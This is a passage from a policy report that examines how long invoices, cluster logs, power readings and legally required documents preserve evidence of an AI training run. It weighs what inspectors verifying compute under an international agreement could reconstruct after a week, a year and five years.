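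| Price per chip-hour | Type of price | Cost of the example run | Chip-hours for $59.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | One-year contract, October 2025 | $36.7 million | 34.8 million |
| $2.35 | One-year contract, March 2026 | $50.8 million | 25.2 million |
| $2.74 | Completed rentals, October 2026 | $59.2 million | 21.6 million |
| $3.53 | Median advertised price, October 2026 | $76.2 million | 16.8 million |
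| $5.97 | Amazon, prepaid | $129 million | 9.9 million |

An inspector with a $59.2 million invoice, but without the contract or the usage report, could conclude only that the developer had rented between about 10 million and 35 million chip-hours.

Contracts priced by electrical capacity have the same problem. Cape Fear Advisors found that customers pay about $40 million per megawatt per year on commitments of three to six months, but only $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year commitments. Depending on the price, $59.2 million could pay for 6 to 25 megawatts over 90 days, and the example run uses 14 megawatts.

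An invoice can also be dated earlier than the computing it covers. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand rentals of every type of AI chip had sold out, so a developer that wanted 10,000 chips in January 2026 would probably have reserved them well in advance. If it had also paid in advance, the invoice might be dated 2025, and an inspector who asked only for invoices from January to March 2026 would miss it.

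### Why invoices outlast technical logs

A company must be able to support the costs and income in its accounts if a tax authority questions them, so tax and accounting law requires it to keep invoices. No comparable general rule covers chip telemetry or job records.

In the United States, companies must keep records for as long as the records may matter to their federal taxes. This usually means three years after the company files its return, or six if it left out a large part of its income. In the European Union, the directive on value-added tax lets each member state set the period. Germany shortened its period for invoices from ten years to eight in 2025, and France requires companies to keep accounting documents for ten years. China's rules on accounting archives, which took effect in 2016, require companies to keep accounting vouchers, including the invoices behind them, for 30 years.

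| Country | Usual period for invoices | Example run's invoices must last until |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 years after filing | 2030 |
| Germany | 8 years | End of 2034 |
| France | 10 years | End of 2036 |
| China | 30 years | End of 2056 |

The dates apply if the developer and the cloud company both keep their accounts by calendar year and the invoices were issued and received in 2026.

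Both companies have to keep the invoice, because it records an expense for one and income for the other. If they are in different countries, one may have to keep its copy much longer than the other. Auditors of companies listed in the United States must also keep their audit papers for seven years, and those papers may include copies of the largest contracts.

A company that has to keep an invoice doesn't necessarily have to keep the usage report behind it. It might need the report to justify the amount if a tax inspector challenged it, but a signed contract and proof of payment would often be enough. It would rarely need the log of commands for its taxes. An inspector who arrived in 2033 might therefore be able to prove that a German developer had paid $59.2 million to a cloud company, but not how many servers it had used on any particular day.

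Some developers have a tax reason to keep more than this. The US research tax credit covers some of the cost of renting computers for research, so a developer that claimed it would want evidence linking the rental to a particular project. An inspector could use that evidence to trace an invoice to a model.

### Purchase, lease, shipping and insurance records

A developer that buys its chips leaves different records, which show how much computing it could have done. An H100 cost between $25,000 and $35,000 in July 2026, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). At those prices, 10,000 chips without servers would cost $250 million to $350 million, roughly four to six times the rental bill for the example run.

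Several other companies would have evidence of a purchase that large.

| Record | Who may have a copy | What an inspector could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order and invoice | Buyer, server maker, distributor | Number and type of chips, price, date |
| Packing list and delivery receipt | Seller, freight company, buyer | Delivery address, perhaps serial numbers |
| Lease or loan agreement | Leasing company or bank, developer | Who owns the chips, and often a list of them |
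| Insurance policy | Insurer, broker, developer | Value and location of the equipment |
| Warranty and repair records | Manufacturer, server maker | Serial numbers, failed parts and replacements |

Serial numbers are the most useful detail. A leasing company has a good reason to record them, since it will want the same chips back. An insurer may know only the total value of the equipment in a building. Even that could expose an undeclared hall full of chips, as a developer would be reluctant to leave $300 million of hardware uninsured. (Exporters of advanced chips may also have to keep records under export-control law.)

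Tax rules can require companies to keep purchase records longer than cloud invoices. In the United States, a company has to keep equipment records until the limitations period ends for the tax year in which it sells or scraps the equipment. If the developer bought its chips in 2025 and scrapped them in 2031, it would have to keep the purchase invoices until about 2035. Chips are often resold, though, and the first buyer's records would not show what later owners did with them.

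A purchase record can't show when a training run took place. The developer could use its 10,000 chips all year to complete four runs like the example, or thousands of smaller jobs, and the invoice for the chips would be the same.

### Training without an invoice

When a company trains a model in its own data center, no cloud provider bills it for the chip-hours, so there may be no outside record of how many it used. An inspector would have the purchase records, the electricity bills and whatever job records and telemetry the company had kept, but no independent usage report to compare them with.

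Some companies keep internal bills. A cloud company that develops its own models may meter its research teams much as it meters its customers. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on usage exports lists "Azure internal" among the types of account that can export cost and usage data, which suggests that at least some of Microsoft's own use of its cloud, Azure, goes through the same billing system. Other large companies charge computing costs to departments so managers can see who is spending the money. A company could change its internal bills without any customer noticing, and it might not treat them as accounting records that it has to keep.

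A company can also create real invoices by splitting into subsidiaries. If one subsidiary owns the chips and another develops the model, tax authorities generally expect the developer to pay the owner about what an unrelated customer would. The invoice would appear in both subsidiaries' accounts, possibly in two countries, but it might cover a year of computing services in a single line.

If a company trains a model on its own chips, the closest thing to a bill in its accounts is depreciation, the share of the chips' purchase price that it counts as a cost each year. If it wrote off $300 million of chips evenly over five years, depreciation for the 90 days of the example run would be about $14.8 million, whether or not the chips were switched on.

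## Records that laws and courts already require

Tax law makes companies keep invoices, and utilities have their own rules on meter records. Several newer laws deal directly with AI models and data centers. Most require a written description of a model or a yearly total, but let the operator delete the underlying job records and power readings. The main exceptions come from security law and orders by regulators and courts.

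### The EU's documentation for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on documenting training. They cover general-purpose models (those that can perform many different tasks), such as the language models behind chatbots. A developer that puts such a model on the EU market must draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the authorities on request, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. The documentation must include the number of parameters, the computing resources and time that training took, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The full list is in *Annex XI*, in the online copy of the Act kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

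This duty has applied since August 2, 2025. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act postponed some other rules but not this one, according to the law firm Cooley. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duty since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to document models they released before August 2025.

Article 53 sets no retention period. Article 54 (also in the Future of Life Institute's copy) requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The representative must keep the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The representative can be the developer's own subsidiary, so its copy may not be independent of the developer.

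Developers can also sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to keep earlier versions of their documentation for the same ten years, so an inspector could see whether a developer had revised its figures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

The code includes a form for the documentation. The table shows some of the form's entries for the example run, assuming a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 12.9 trillion tokens. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request more precise figures than national authorities can.

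| Field | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 90 days | 1 to 3 months |
| Hardware time | 900,000 H100-days | Not included |
| Operations | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Energy | 30,000 MWh | 30,000 MWh |
| Parameters | 400 billion | 100 to 500 billion |
| Training data | 13 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens |

An official with the figures in the left-hand column could check them against each other. Six operations per parameter per token gives 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The hardware time implies 40% utilization, and the energy works out to an average of about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. These values are plausible, but a dishonest developer could easily calculate a false set that is equally consistent.

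The form accepts estimates as well as measurements. A developer that doesn't know its energy use can calculate it from the computing resources, in which case the two figures will always be consistent. If a cloud company withholds the necessary information, the developer can enter "N/A" for energy and state what is missing.

The figures are also rounded. Hardware time needs to be reported to only one significant figure, so 900,000 H100-days could mean anything from 850,000 to 950,000, a range of 2.4 million chip-hours. The example run's Slurm records show 20.8 million chip-hours and its cloud bill shows 21.6 million, but both would be entered as 900,000 H100-days.

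The AI Office can request additional information it needs for its work, which might include job records or telemetry. The code's documentation commitments don't specifically require developers to keep these records, so a developer could have deleted them before the request. But the code does require signatories to check the quality of their documentation and protect it from unintended changes, so a careful company would probably keep some supporting evidence.

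Access is also narrow. Officials must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, ask only for what is strictly necessary, and keep trade secrets confidential. Companies that build products on a model do not receive its training computation or energy figures. International inspectors have no right of access under these rules, so an agreement would have to create one.

The duty also depends on whether the developer releases the model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A developer that trained a model in secret and never released it might therefore not have to give the EU any documentation, even though this is the kind of training run an inspector would most want to know about.

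The Act can require a record earlier. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, or after the developer knows that it will. The example run would pass that threshold at the end of January 2026, two months before training ended, and its developer would have known this when planning the run. The notice would show that a large model existed, but the Commission would still have no job records or power readings to check the total against.

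### Six-month logs of high-risk systems

The AI Act also sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk AI systems in operation, such as software that ranks job applicants or identifies people from camera images. This minimum does not apply to training logs.

These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. The records are meant to help providers and users notice risks and follow how the systems perform after release. For remote biometric identification, the records must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

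Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change this period. A camera operator's logs might show that someone used the system on a certain afternoon, but they would contain nothing about the chips that trained the model.

The logging duties are also not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The same dates apply to a separate duty to keep technical documentation for high-risk systems for ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*.

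### When the AI Office can order a company to keep data

The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office one power that could cover underlying records. The office can now order some companies to keep all the data and documents it considers necessary to check their compliance with the Act. The regulation sets no maximum period for such an order. A company that disobeys can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

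The power applies mainly to AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. OpenAI's ChatGPT would be an example. The power also covers AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Some systems are excepted, including some for law enforcement and financial services.

It is less clear whether the AI Office could use this power to preserve the records of a training run. The data must be necessary to assess compliance with the Act, and a company could argue that a scheduler's database or a rack's power readings have little to do with whether a chatbot meets its legal requirements. That argument would be weaker in a dispute about the training itself. No court has yet decided the point in a well-known case.

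For these systems, officials can also enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and seal rooms and books during an inspection. Those powers would help anyone investigating a training run, but officials could not use them at a data center in the United States or China.

The Commission has separate powers over the models themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and require the developer to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators did. These rules took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They are designed for testing a finished model, but officials who could read its source code might also learn something about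 how the developer trained it.

### American laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the operations used in any later fine-tuning. The example run used less than a third of that. A 90-day run at the same utilization would need about 32,500 H100s to reach the threshold.

Developers covered by the law must publish a report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. None of these documents has to include a training run's job records, chip-hours or power use.

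SB 53 contains one explicit retention duty. A developer may remove trade secrets and some other sensitive information from the documents it publishes, but it must then keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, if a developer removed the size of a planned training run from its framework before publication, it would have to keep the original figure for five years. The developer has no duty to include such a figure in the framework.

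The threshold may lead developers to keep better records. A developer that trained a model with just under 10²⁶ operations would want evidence that the total was below the threshold, and that total has to include later training. But the law doesn't specify how to count the operations or how long to keep the calculation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterward. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Even the original bill would not have required developers to keep the records of the machines that trained the model.

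A similar law in Illinois also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors may want more than the published documents, so developers could end up keeping more evidence than they do now. But the auditors will be checking safety practices, and a complete account of every chip-hour would go well beyond that.

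President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led the federal government to require reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed two bills that would bring back some federal oversight. The first, the Secure AI Act, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. Developers would have to provide the model's weights and the configuration files and software needed to run it, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm King & Spalding. They would also have to enter the model in a public registry.

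The agency could use those files to test what the model can do, but they would be much less useful for finding out how many chips had trained it. The bill defines a frontier model by its performance on tasks that pose serious risks and sets no fixed threshold for computation, so developers could find out whether the law applied without calculating how many operations the training used. As in the EU, the duty would begin only when a developer planned to release the model.

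### Energy totals

Warner's second bill would require every data center with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more to report its electricity use each year, whether or not it ran AI. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports. Operators would also have to disclose their water use, backup generators and power contracts. A site that housed only the example run, at 14 megawatts, would be exempt.

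The bill would cancel confidentiality clauses that prevent these disclosures. This could help inspectors, because utilities and landlords often have information that their contracts prevent them from sharing. Knowingly failing to report, or filing a materially misleading report, could cost an operator up to $100,000 a day.

King & Spalding thought the bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the congressional session ended, but expected the issues to come up again in 2027.

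The EU already requires reports at a much lower threshold. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and more detailed rules from 2024, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report to a European database every year. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. Operators report the energy use of the whole site and of its computing equipment, along with figures such as water consumption. The Commission publishes results for each country and for the EU, but keeps the reports on individual sites confidential.

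A yearly total is an even poorer record of a single run than the monthly totals on an electricity bill. If the example run's site drew 14 megawatts throughout 2026, its reported total would be about 123 gigawatt-hours, and the run would account for a quarter of that.

The reports are still useful for finding large sites and estimating how much computing they could have done. An operator that reported 123 gigawatt-hours to the EU but showed inspectors only enough chips to use half of that would have to explain the difference. Operators also need meters to prepare the reports, but one reading a month would be enough to produce the yearly figure.

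### Export-control records

US export controls require companies to keep records about the chips themselves for longer. Companies that export controlled goods, or take part in certain other transactions involving them, must keep the related records for five years, including contracts, invoices, shipping documents, licenses and correspondence. The five years start from the latest of several events, including the export, any later re-export the company knows about, and the end of the transaction.

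The Commerce Department can inspect these records and demand copies. Once an agency has asked for a record, the company may not destroy it without that agency's written permission, even after the five years have passed. An international retention duty could use a similar rule to prevent companies from waiting out a slow investigation.

If a US company had exported the example run's 10,000 chips in November 2025, it would have to keep its export records until at least November 2030. Those records would show who bought the chips and where the company sent them, and might also include serial numbers. If the developer had bought and used the chips in the United States, there would normally be no export and so no export records.

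In 2024, the US Commerce Department began offering some foreign data centers advance approval to receive advanced chips. Approved operators must file reports and allow US officials to conduct on-site reviews. These reports and reviews could reveal much more about a site's chips and customers than an ordinary export file, but the program covers only operators that apply and are approved.

### Security logs

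Cybersecurity laws come closest to requiring data centers to keep raw records. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to record how their networks are running and any security incidents, and to keep the logs for at least six months. Network operators include network owners, network managers and companies that provide network services, so the law should cover data centers. Police and other authorities can demand operators' cooperation. An amended version of the law, in effect since January 2026, keeps the six-month rule.

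If the example run had taken place in China, the operator could have deleted the first day's network logs in July 2026 and the last day's at the end of September. The logs could have shown 1,250 machines exchanging data in step if the operator had recorded traffic between servers, but they would have shown very little of the training if it had recorded only logins and security alerts. The law doesn't specify whether a scheduler's job records count as network logs.

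China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies that offer such services to the public to explain the source, size and type of their training data if the authorities ask during an inspection. A company would need some records to answer, but a summary could be enough.

An EU security rule, Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, comes even closer to covering scheduler records and telemetry. It applies to cloud companies and data-center service providers, among others. Their logs should include, where appropriate, events such as administrators' actions, physical access to the site, and the use and performance of system resources. Job records and chip utilization could both fall under the last of these.

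Providers must keep these logs for a period that they choose in advance, and a provider that chose 30 days would comply. The rules cover companies that provide services to others, so a developer that trained a model in its own private data center would probably not have to follow them as a data-center provider.

The table shows how the main legal duties would apply to the example run if it had taken place in each law's jurisdiction and the developer had released the model in the EU on June 1, 2026.

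| Law | What someone must keep or report | Who can see it | Date for the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model documentation | AI Office and national authorities | Keep until June 2036 |
| California SB 53 | Unredacted versions of published documents | Not public; the state could seek them in enforcement | None, because the run is below the threshold |
| EU energy rules | Yearly energy total | EU and national governments; the public sees combined figures | Report by May 2027 |
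| US export controls | Sales and shipping records | Commerce Department | Keep until November 2030 or later |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network logs | Police and other authorities | Keep until July to September 2026 |
| EU security rules | Security and system logs | National authorities | The provider decides |

Only the last two laws apply to logs that machines produce while running. One sets a retention period of six months, and the other sets no fixed minimum. The rules on utilities' meter readings are stricter, but they apply to the utility, not the developer.

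### The order to keep ChatGPT's output

A court can require a company to keep records that it would otherwise delete. In December 2023, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train AI models without permission. Its lawyers wanted to search ChatGPT's output for copies of those articles. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days after a user deleted them, so some of the evidence was disappearing during the case.

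On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with most output generated through OpenAI's API. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or business customers whose contracts provided for no data retention.

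OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had nothing to do with the lawsuit. It also argued that saving so much data would take a lot of engineering work, and that the newspaper was only guessing that deleted chats would contain useful evidence. Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June.

In October 2025, Judge Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended OpenAI's duty under the order to save new chats, as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved and continue saving chats from certain accounts that the newspaper had identified. The saved chats did not become public. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the other side's lawyers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

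For about four and a half months, OpenAI saved a huge volume of data that it would normally have erased. This is good evidence that a developer can change its retention practice quickly when it has to. Job records and power readings for a training run would take up far less space and contain much less personal information, so OpenAI's main objection would hardly apply to them. A developer that refused would more likely cite trade secrets.

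The order covered the output of finished models, but not the scheduler or power records of the runs that produced them. Parties to an American lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect the case, even without a specific order. In a copyright dispute, that evidence would normally include the training data and might include an experiment tracker's list of datasets. A judge would have less reason to consider the racks' electricity use relevant.

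The litigation also shows that a record can survive and still lose much of its value. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased data from a machine that the newspaper's lawyers had been using to search the training data. The engineers recovered most of the files, but not the original folder structure or file names, and the lawyers said they could no longer use the files to work out where the newspaper's articles had been used to build the models. An inspector would have a similar problem with a scheduler's database that lacked its server names.

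A court order cannot bring back what a company deleted before the dispute began. OpenAI erased two collections of books in 2022, before authors sued it, and those authors had to argue over the company's messages about why it had done so. If a court had ordered the developer of the example run on April 1, 2026, the day after training ended, to preserve its chip readings, a site with Prometheus' default settings would have had only the readings from the last 15 days of the run left.

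## What can be reconstructed after a week, a year and five years

An inspector could reconstruct less of the example run as time passes, because each record system deletes its data on its own schedule. The table compares the main records and labels each retention period as a software default, a provider's practice or a legal duty.

| Record | What it can prove | Retention | Main holder | Second copy | How easily the holder can change it |
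|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm job records | Account, servers and times of each job | No limit (default) | Operator | Rarely | Easily |
| Kubernetes entries | Chips requested, times, most recent servers | Jobs until deleted, 12,500 finished pods, events for one hour (defaults) | Operator | Only if the operator archives them | Easily |
| Server event logs | That a server was on, and some of its faults | Until the log fills up (default) | Operator | Only if the operator forwards them | Easily, though clearing a log often leaves a trace |
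| Chip readings | How busy the chips were and how much power they used | 15 days (Prometheus default) | Operator | Rarely | Fairly easily |
| Rack power readings | Energy, and when a run started and stopped | One month or one year in two products (defaults) | Operator | Sometimes the software vendor | Fairly easily |
| Utility meter readings | Energy used by the whole site | About 1 year in the US, 40 months in Britain (duties) | Utility | Often | With difficulty |
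| Experiment tracker | Model size, settings and progress | Until someone deletes the run (default) | Developer or vendor | Yes, if a vendor hosts it | Easy to delete |
| Checkpoints | The model at one moment in training | The developer decides | Developer | Rarely | Easy to delete, harder to invent |
| Cloud usage data | Servers rented, and for how long | 7 years at Microsoft, 13 months in Amazon's standard tool (practices) | Cloud company | Often the customer | With difficulty |
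| Cloud audit logs | Who created or deleted servers | 90 days at Amazon and Microsoft, 400 at Google (practices) | Cloud company | If the customer saves one | Customers cannot change them |
| Invoices | Who paid whom, and how much | 3 to 30 years (duties) | Buyer and seller | Yes | With difficulty |
| Export records | Number and type of chips | 5 years in the US (duty) | Exporter | Often the buyer | With difficulty |
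| EU model documentation | The developer's declared figures | 10 years (duty) | Developer or its representative | If officials ask for it | The developer writes it |

The most detailed machine records tend to disappear first, and usually only the operator has them. Financial records last longest, and at least two parties keep them, because the buyer and seller may each need to prove what they agreed to.

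Under the default settings, Slurm keeps job records forever, but readings from the chips last only 15 days. An inspector could check Slurm's chip-hours against those readings only during that time.

### Two sites and three inspections

Suppose two developers in the United States each completed the example run on their own chips, from January 1 to March 31, 2026. One developer turned on Slurm's accounting and otherwise left its software on default settings. It used Prometheus for chip readings, DCImanager 6 for rack power and MLflow to track the experiment. Each of its servers has an event log that holds 200 entries and gains two a day. The other developer also used MLflow but archived its job records, chip readings and power readings as Oak Ridge does.

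At the site on default settings, an inspector would find the following records on each date.

| Record | One week later (April 7, 2026) | One year later (March 31, 2027) | Five years later (March 31, 2031) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job records | All 471 | All 471 | All 471, if the database outlasted the cluster |
| Server event logs | Whole run | None | None |
| Chip readings | Last nine days | None | None |
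| Rack power readings | Whole run | Last day | None |
| Utility meter readings | Whole run | The utility may have deleted most of them | The utility has probably deleted them |
| Tracker's database file | Whole run | Whole run, unless someone deleted it | Whole run, if the file outlasted the server |

### After one week

At the site on default settings, the inspector could answer all four questions, though with more confidence in some answers than in others. The chips would still be in their racks, so the inspector could count them. The job records would show which account had used which servers. After confirming that each server held eight chips, the inspector could also use these records to calculate a total of 20.8 million chip-hours.

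The inspector could calculate the 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations from the model size and token count in the tracker. The inspector could also use nine days of chip readings to check whether the chips had worked at a plausible rate, but would have to assume that the other 81 days were similar. The last of the readings would expire on April 15, so the inspector should copy them first.

At the archiving site, the inspector would have chip and power readings for all 90 days, probably with the job's details attached. These readings would support a much firmer estimate of how much work the chips did. Both inspections would depend on the developer's tracker for anything about the model itself.

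### After one year

By March 31, 2027, the site on default settings could still show who had used the chips and for how many hours. (If the operator had copied the sample settings in Slurm's manual, only the job records from March would remain.) The tracker would still contain descriptions of the model and its training. But the developer's staff administer both databases, and almost all the readings that could have been used to check them would be gone. The utility might still have its own readings, since it must keep them for at least one year but doesn't have to delete them after that.

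The inspector would also be less sure which physical chips had done the work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the site would have replaced about 45 of its 10,000 chips. The number could be much higher in a more heavily used cluster. Meta attributed 148 interruptions in 54 days to faulty chips, and if each had led to a replacement, the rate would be about 6% a year, or 600 chips at this site. Operators also move or sell servers, so a count in 2027 would be weak evidence of what was in the racks in early 2026.

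Under Oak Ridge's schedule, the averaged readings leave the searchable databases after a year, but staff can still retrieve them from compressed files and so could answer the same questions as before, though more slowly.

### After five years

Most of the hardware could be gone by 2031, and Slurm's database would survive only if someone had moved it before dismantling the cluster. If nobody did, the site on default settings might be unable to answer any of the four questions from its own operating records. A surviving database would give the inspector an account name, a total of chip-hours and the names of 1,250 dismantled servers.

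Records kept outside the site would add a little information. Tax law might still require the developer to keep its purchase invoices, which would show how many chips it bought. If it had released the model in the EU, its representative would have to keep the technical documentation until 2036. The best surviving figure for the amount of computation could then be one the developer calculated and declared itself. A developer that had rented its chips from Microsoft would be easier to check, because the usage data should still exist.

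*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) points out that the EU's ten-year rule for high-risk AI systems covers documents but does not require the exact model or its weights to stay available. An inspector could therefore have a complete description of a model but no model to test it against.

At the archiving site, the compressed files from the run would have expired during the first three months of 2031, but the tape archive should still have copies. With the data dictionaries, the inspector could still find out who had used the chips, when, and how hard the chips had worked. Serial numbers attached to the readings could help identify the parts. To find out what the chips had been used to train, the inspector would still need the developer's tracker, code and checkpoints.

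### What a retention duty would have to add

Proposals for international agreements on AI have paid little attention to how long records last. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the policies in eight proposals into categories. Seven include a registry of chip locations, five include reports on how operators use their computing power, and three include re-running declared work. None of the categories is a minimum period for keeping records, although work can't be re-run without its records.

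The two inspections suggest that a retention duty would require operators to stop deleting many records they already make and to start making others.

| Gap | Records that operators need only keep | Records that they would have to create |
|---|---|---|
| A common minimum period | Job records, power readings, tracker files | None |
| A link from each job to physical chips | Server names in job records, chip codes in telemetry | A dated inventory of every chip, server and rack position |
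| Chip measurements | Readings every 30 seconds | Faster power readings, if inspectors want to recognize training from them |
| Synchronized clocks | The times already in each record | A log of how far each system's clock differs from a shared reference |
| Protection against later changes | Database and audit logs, where the operator has turned them on | Regular hashes of the records, held by someone else |
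| Custody after a closure or a hardware change | Vendors' copies, servers' event logs | A named successor and a receipt for each transfer |

The minimum retention period should start when a run ends, so that records from its first weeks do not expire before the rest. Five years would match the US rule on export records, but a shorter period could still be useful if inspections were frequent.

A duty would also need a size threshold, and the right threshold could change quickly. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued, a developer in 2031 could match the example run's model with about 41 H100s over 90 days, and a duty that applied only to sites with thousands of chips would not cover that run.

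The most important missing record is the inventory that links server names to chips. General US export rules don't require one, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The Commerce Department's files show how many chips a company has received over time, which may differ from how many it has now. Foreign data centers with the department's advance approval already have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, so an inventory requirement would not be new to the industry. At 100 bytes per chip, an inventory for the example run would be about one megabyte, plus a line for each repair or move.

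Inspectors would still have to check the inventory against working hardware. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme that used non-working replicas of servers to deceive inspectors.

Accurate clocks matter more for matching thousands of events across systems than for timing a single event. The example run stopped for ten minutes about every 4.6 hours. If the power meter's clock was one hour fast, an inspector could spot the error because all 471 starts would be shifted by an hour. But if 1,250 servers each had a different error that changed over time, the inspector would struggle to tell which fault had stopped the run. Each system could record its difference from a reference clock once a day at almost no cost.

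To protect records against later changes, an operator could calculate a hash of each day's records and give it to an outside body. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so 90 days of hashes would total less than 3 kilobytes, and the outside body would learn nothing about the records' contents. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a stricter version for training records, in which each entry's hash also depends on the previous one, so changing an early entry changes every later hash. According to the paper, such a ledger shows that the record is intact but does not prove that the training happened as recorded.

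A custody rule would have prevented some of the losses when Neptune closed. It could require a vendor to transfer its copies, with their format descriptions, to a named custodian before shutting down, and an operator to copy its servers' event logs before scrapping the hardware.

An international institution could be the custodian. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) analyzed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral ones. If only two countries signed an AI agreement, each might prefer to hold the other's hashes itself.

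### What verification researchers propose to store

Most records in data centers today describe the machines. Verification researchers want operators to store evidence of the training itself, so that a verifier can test it.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is an early proposal for chips to save occasional snapshots of the part of the model in their memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only a fragment. Frequent snapshots would slow training, since other chips may have to wait while one chip saves a snapshot. The proposal therefore calls for as few as possible while still getting at least one relevant snapshot from every chip used in a large run. The chip's built-in software would also have to work out which region of memory held the model, which differs between training programs.

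Researchers call re-running training between saved checkpoints "proof-of-learning". *SciCheck* (2026) reports that later work found a dishonest developer could produce logs that passed this test for less than the cost of honest training.

*SciCheck* also describes a way to reduce the storage. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the developer commits to all of that epoch's checkpoints with a single hash. The verifier then chooses which segments to check, and the developer can delete the others. Developers may train large language models on most of their data only once, so an epoch could last for the whole run and the method would save no storage. The developer could instead commit to the checkpoints once a day and delete those the verifier doesn't choose. For the example run, the developer would hold 24 hourly checkpoints at a time, about 134 terabytes, and keep two consecutive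 ones from each day for later inspection. Over 90 days, these would take up about 1,000 terabytes, a twelfth of the space needed for every hourly checkpoint.

A stored training record is useful to an inspector only if it belongs to the model being inspected. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a test for this. The verifier calculates a short code from the finished model, looks for the same code in its stored training transcript, and then checks whether a recorded training step follows the method the developer declared in advance. A developer that presented a different model's transcript would fail the code check.

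*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data center. Devices on the network cables would calculate hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator would store the traffic itself for as long as the agreement required. Both sides could note the time as each hash arrived, which would also help with unsynchronized clocks.

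The verifier could later pick a hash and challenge the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of catching at least one, however many records there were. The verifier would have to choose how much traffic each hash covered. One hash per month would be easy to store, but each challenge would require repeating a month of computing.

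Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. Deutsche Börse in Germany has dozens of devices that record the exact time of trades, and regulators expect complete records even though some traders try to hide what they are doing.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips serving a finished model to customers would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data center's cost. For 10,000 chips doing the same work for 90 days, the upper limits would be about 31 petabytes and €550,000. A training run would send much less data out of the building, so the traffic record would contain less information about it. Cankaya's team is planning separate devices for the traffic between chips.

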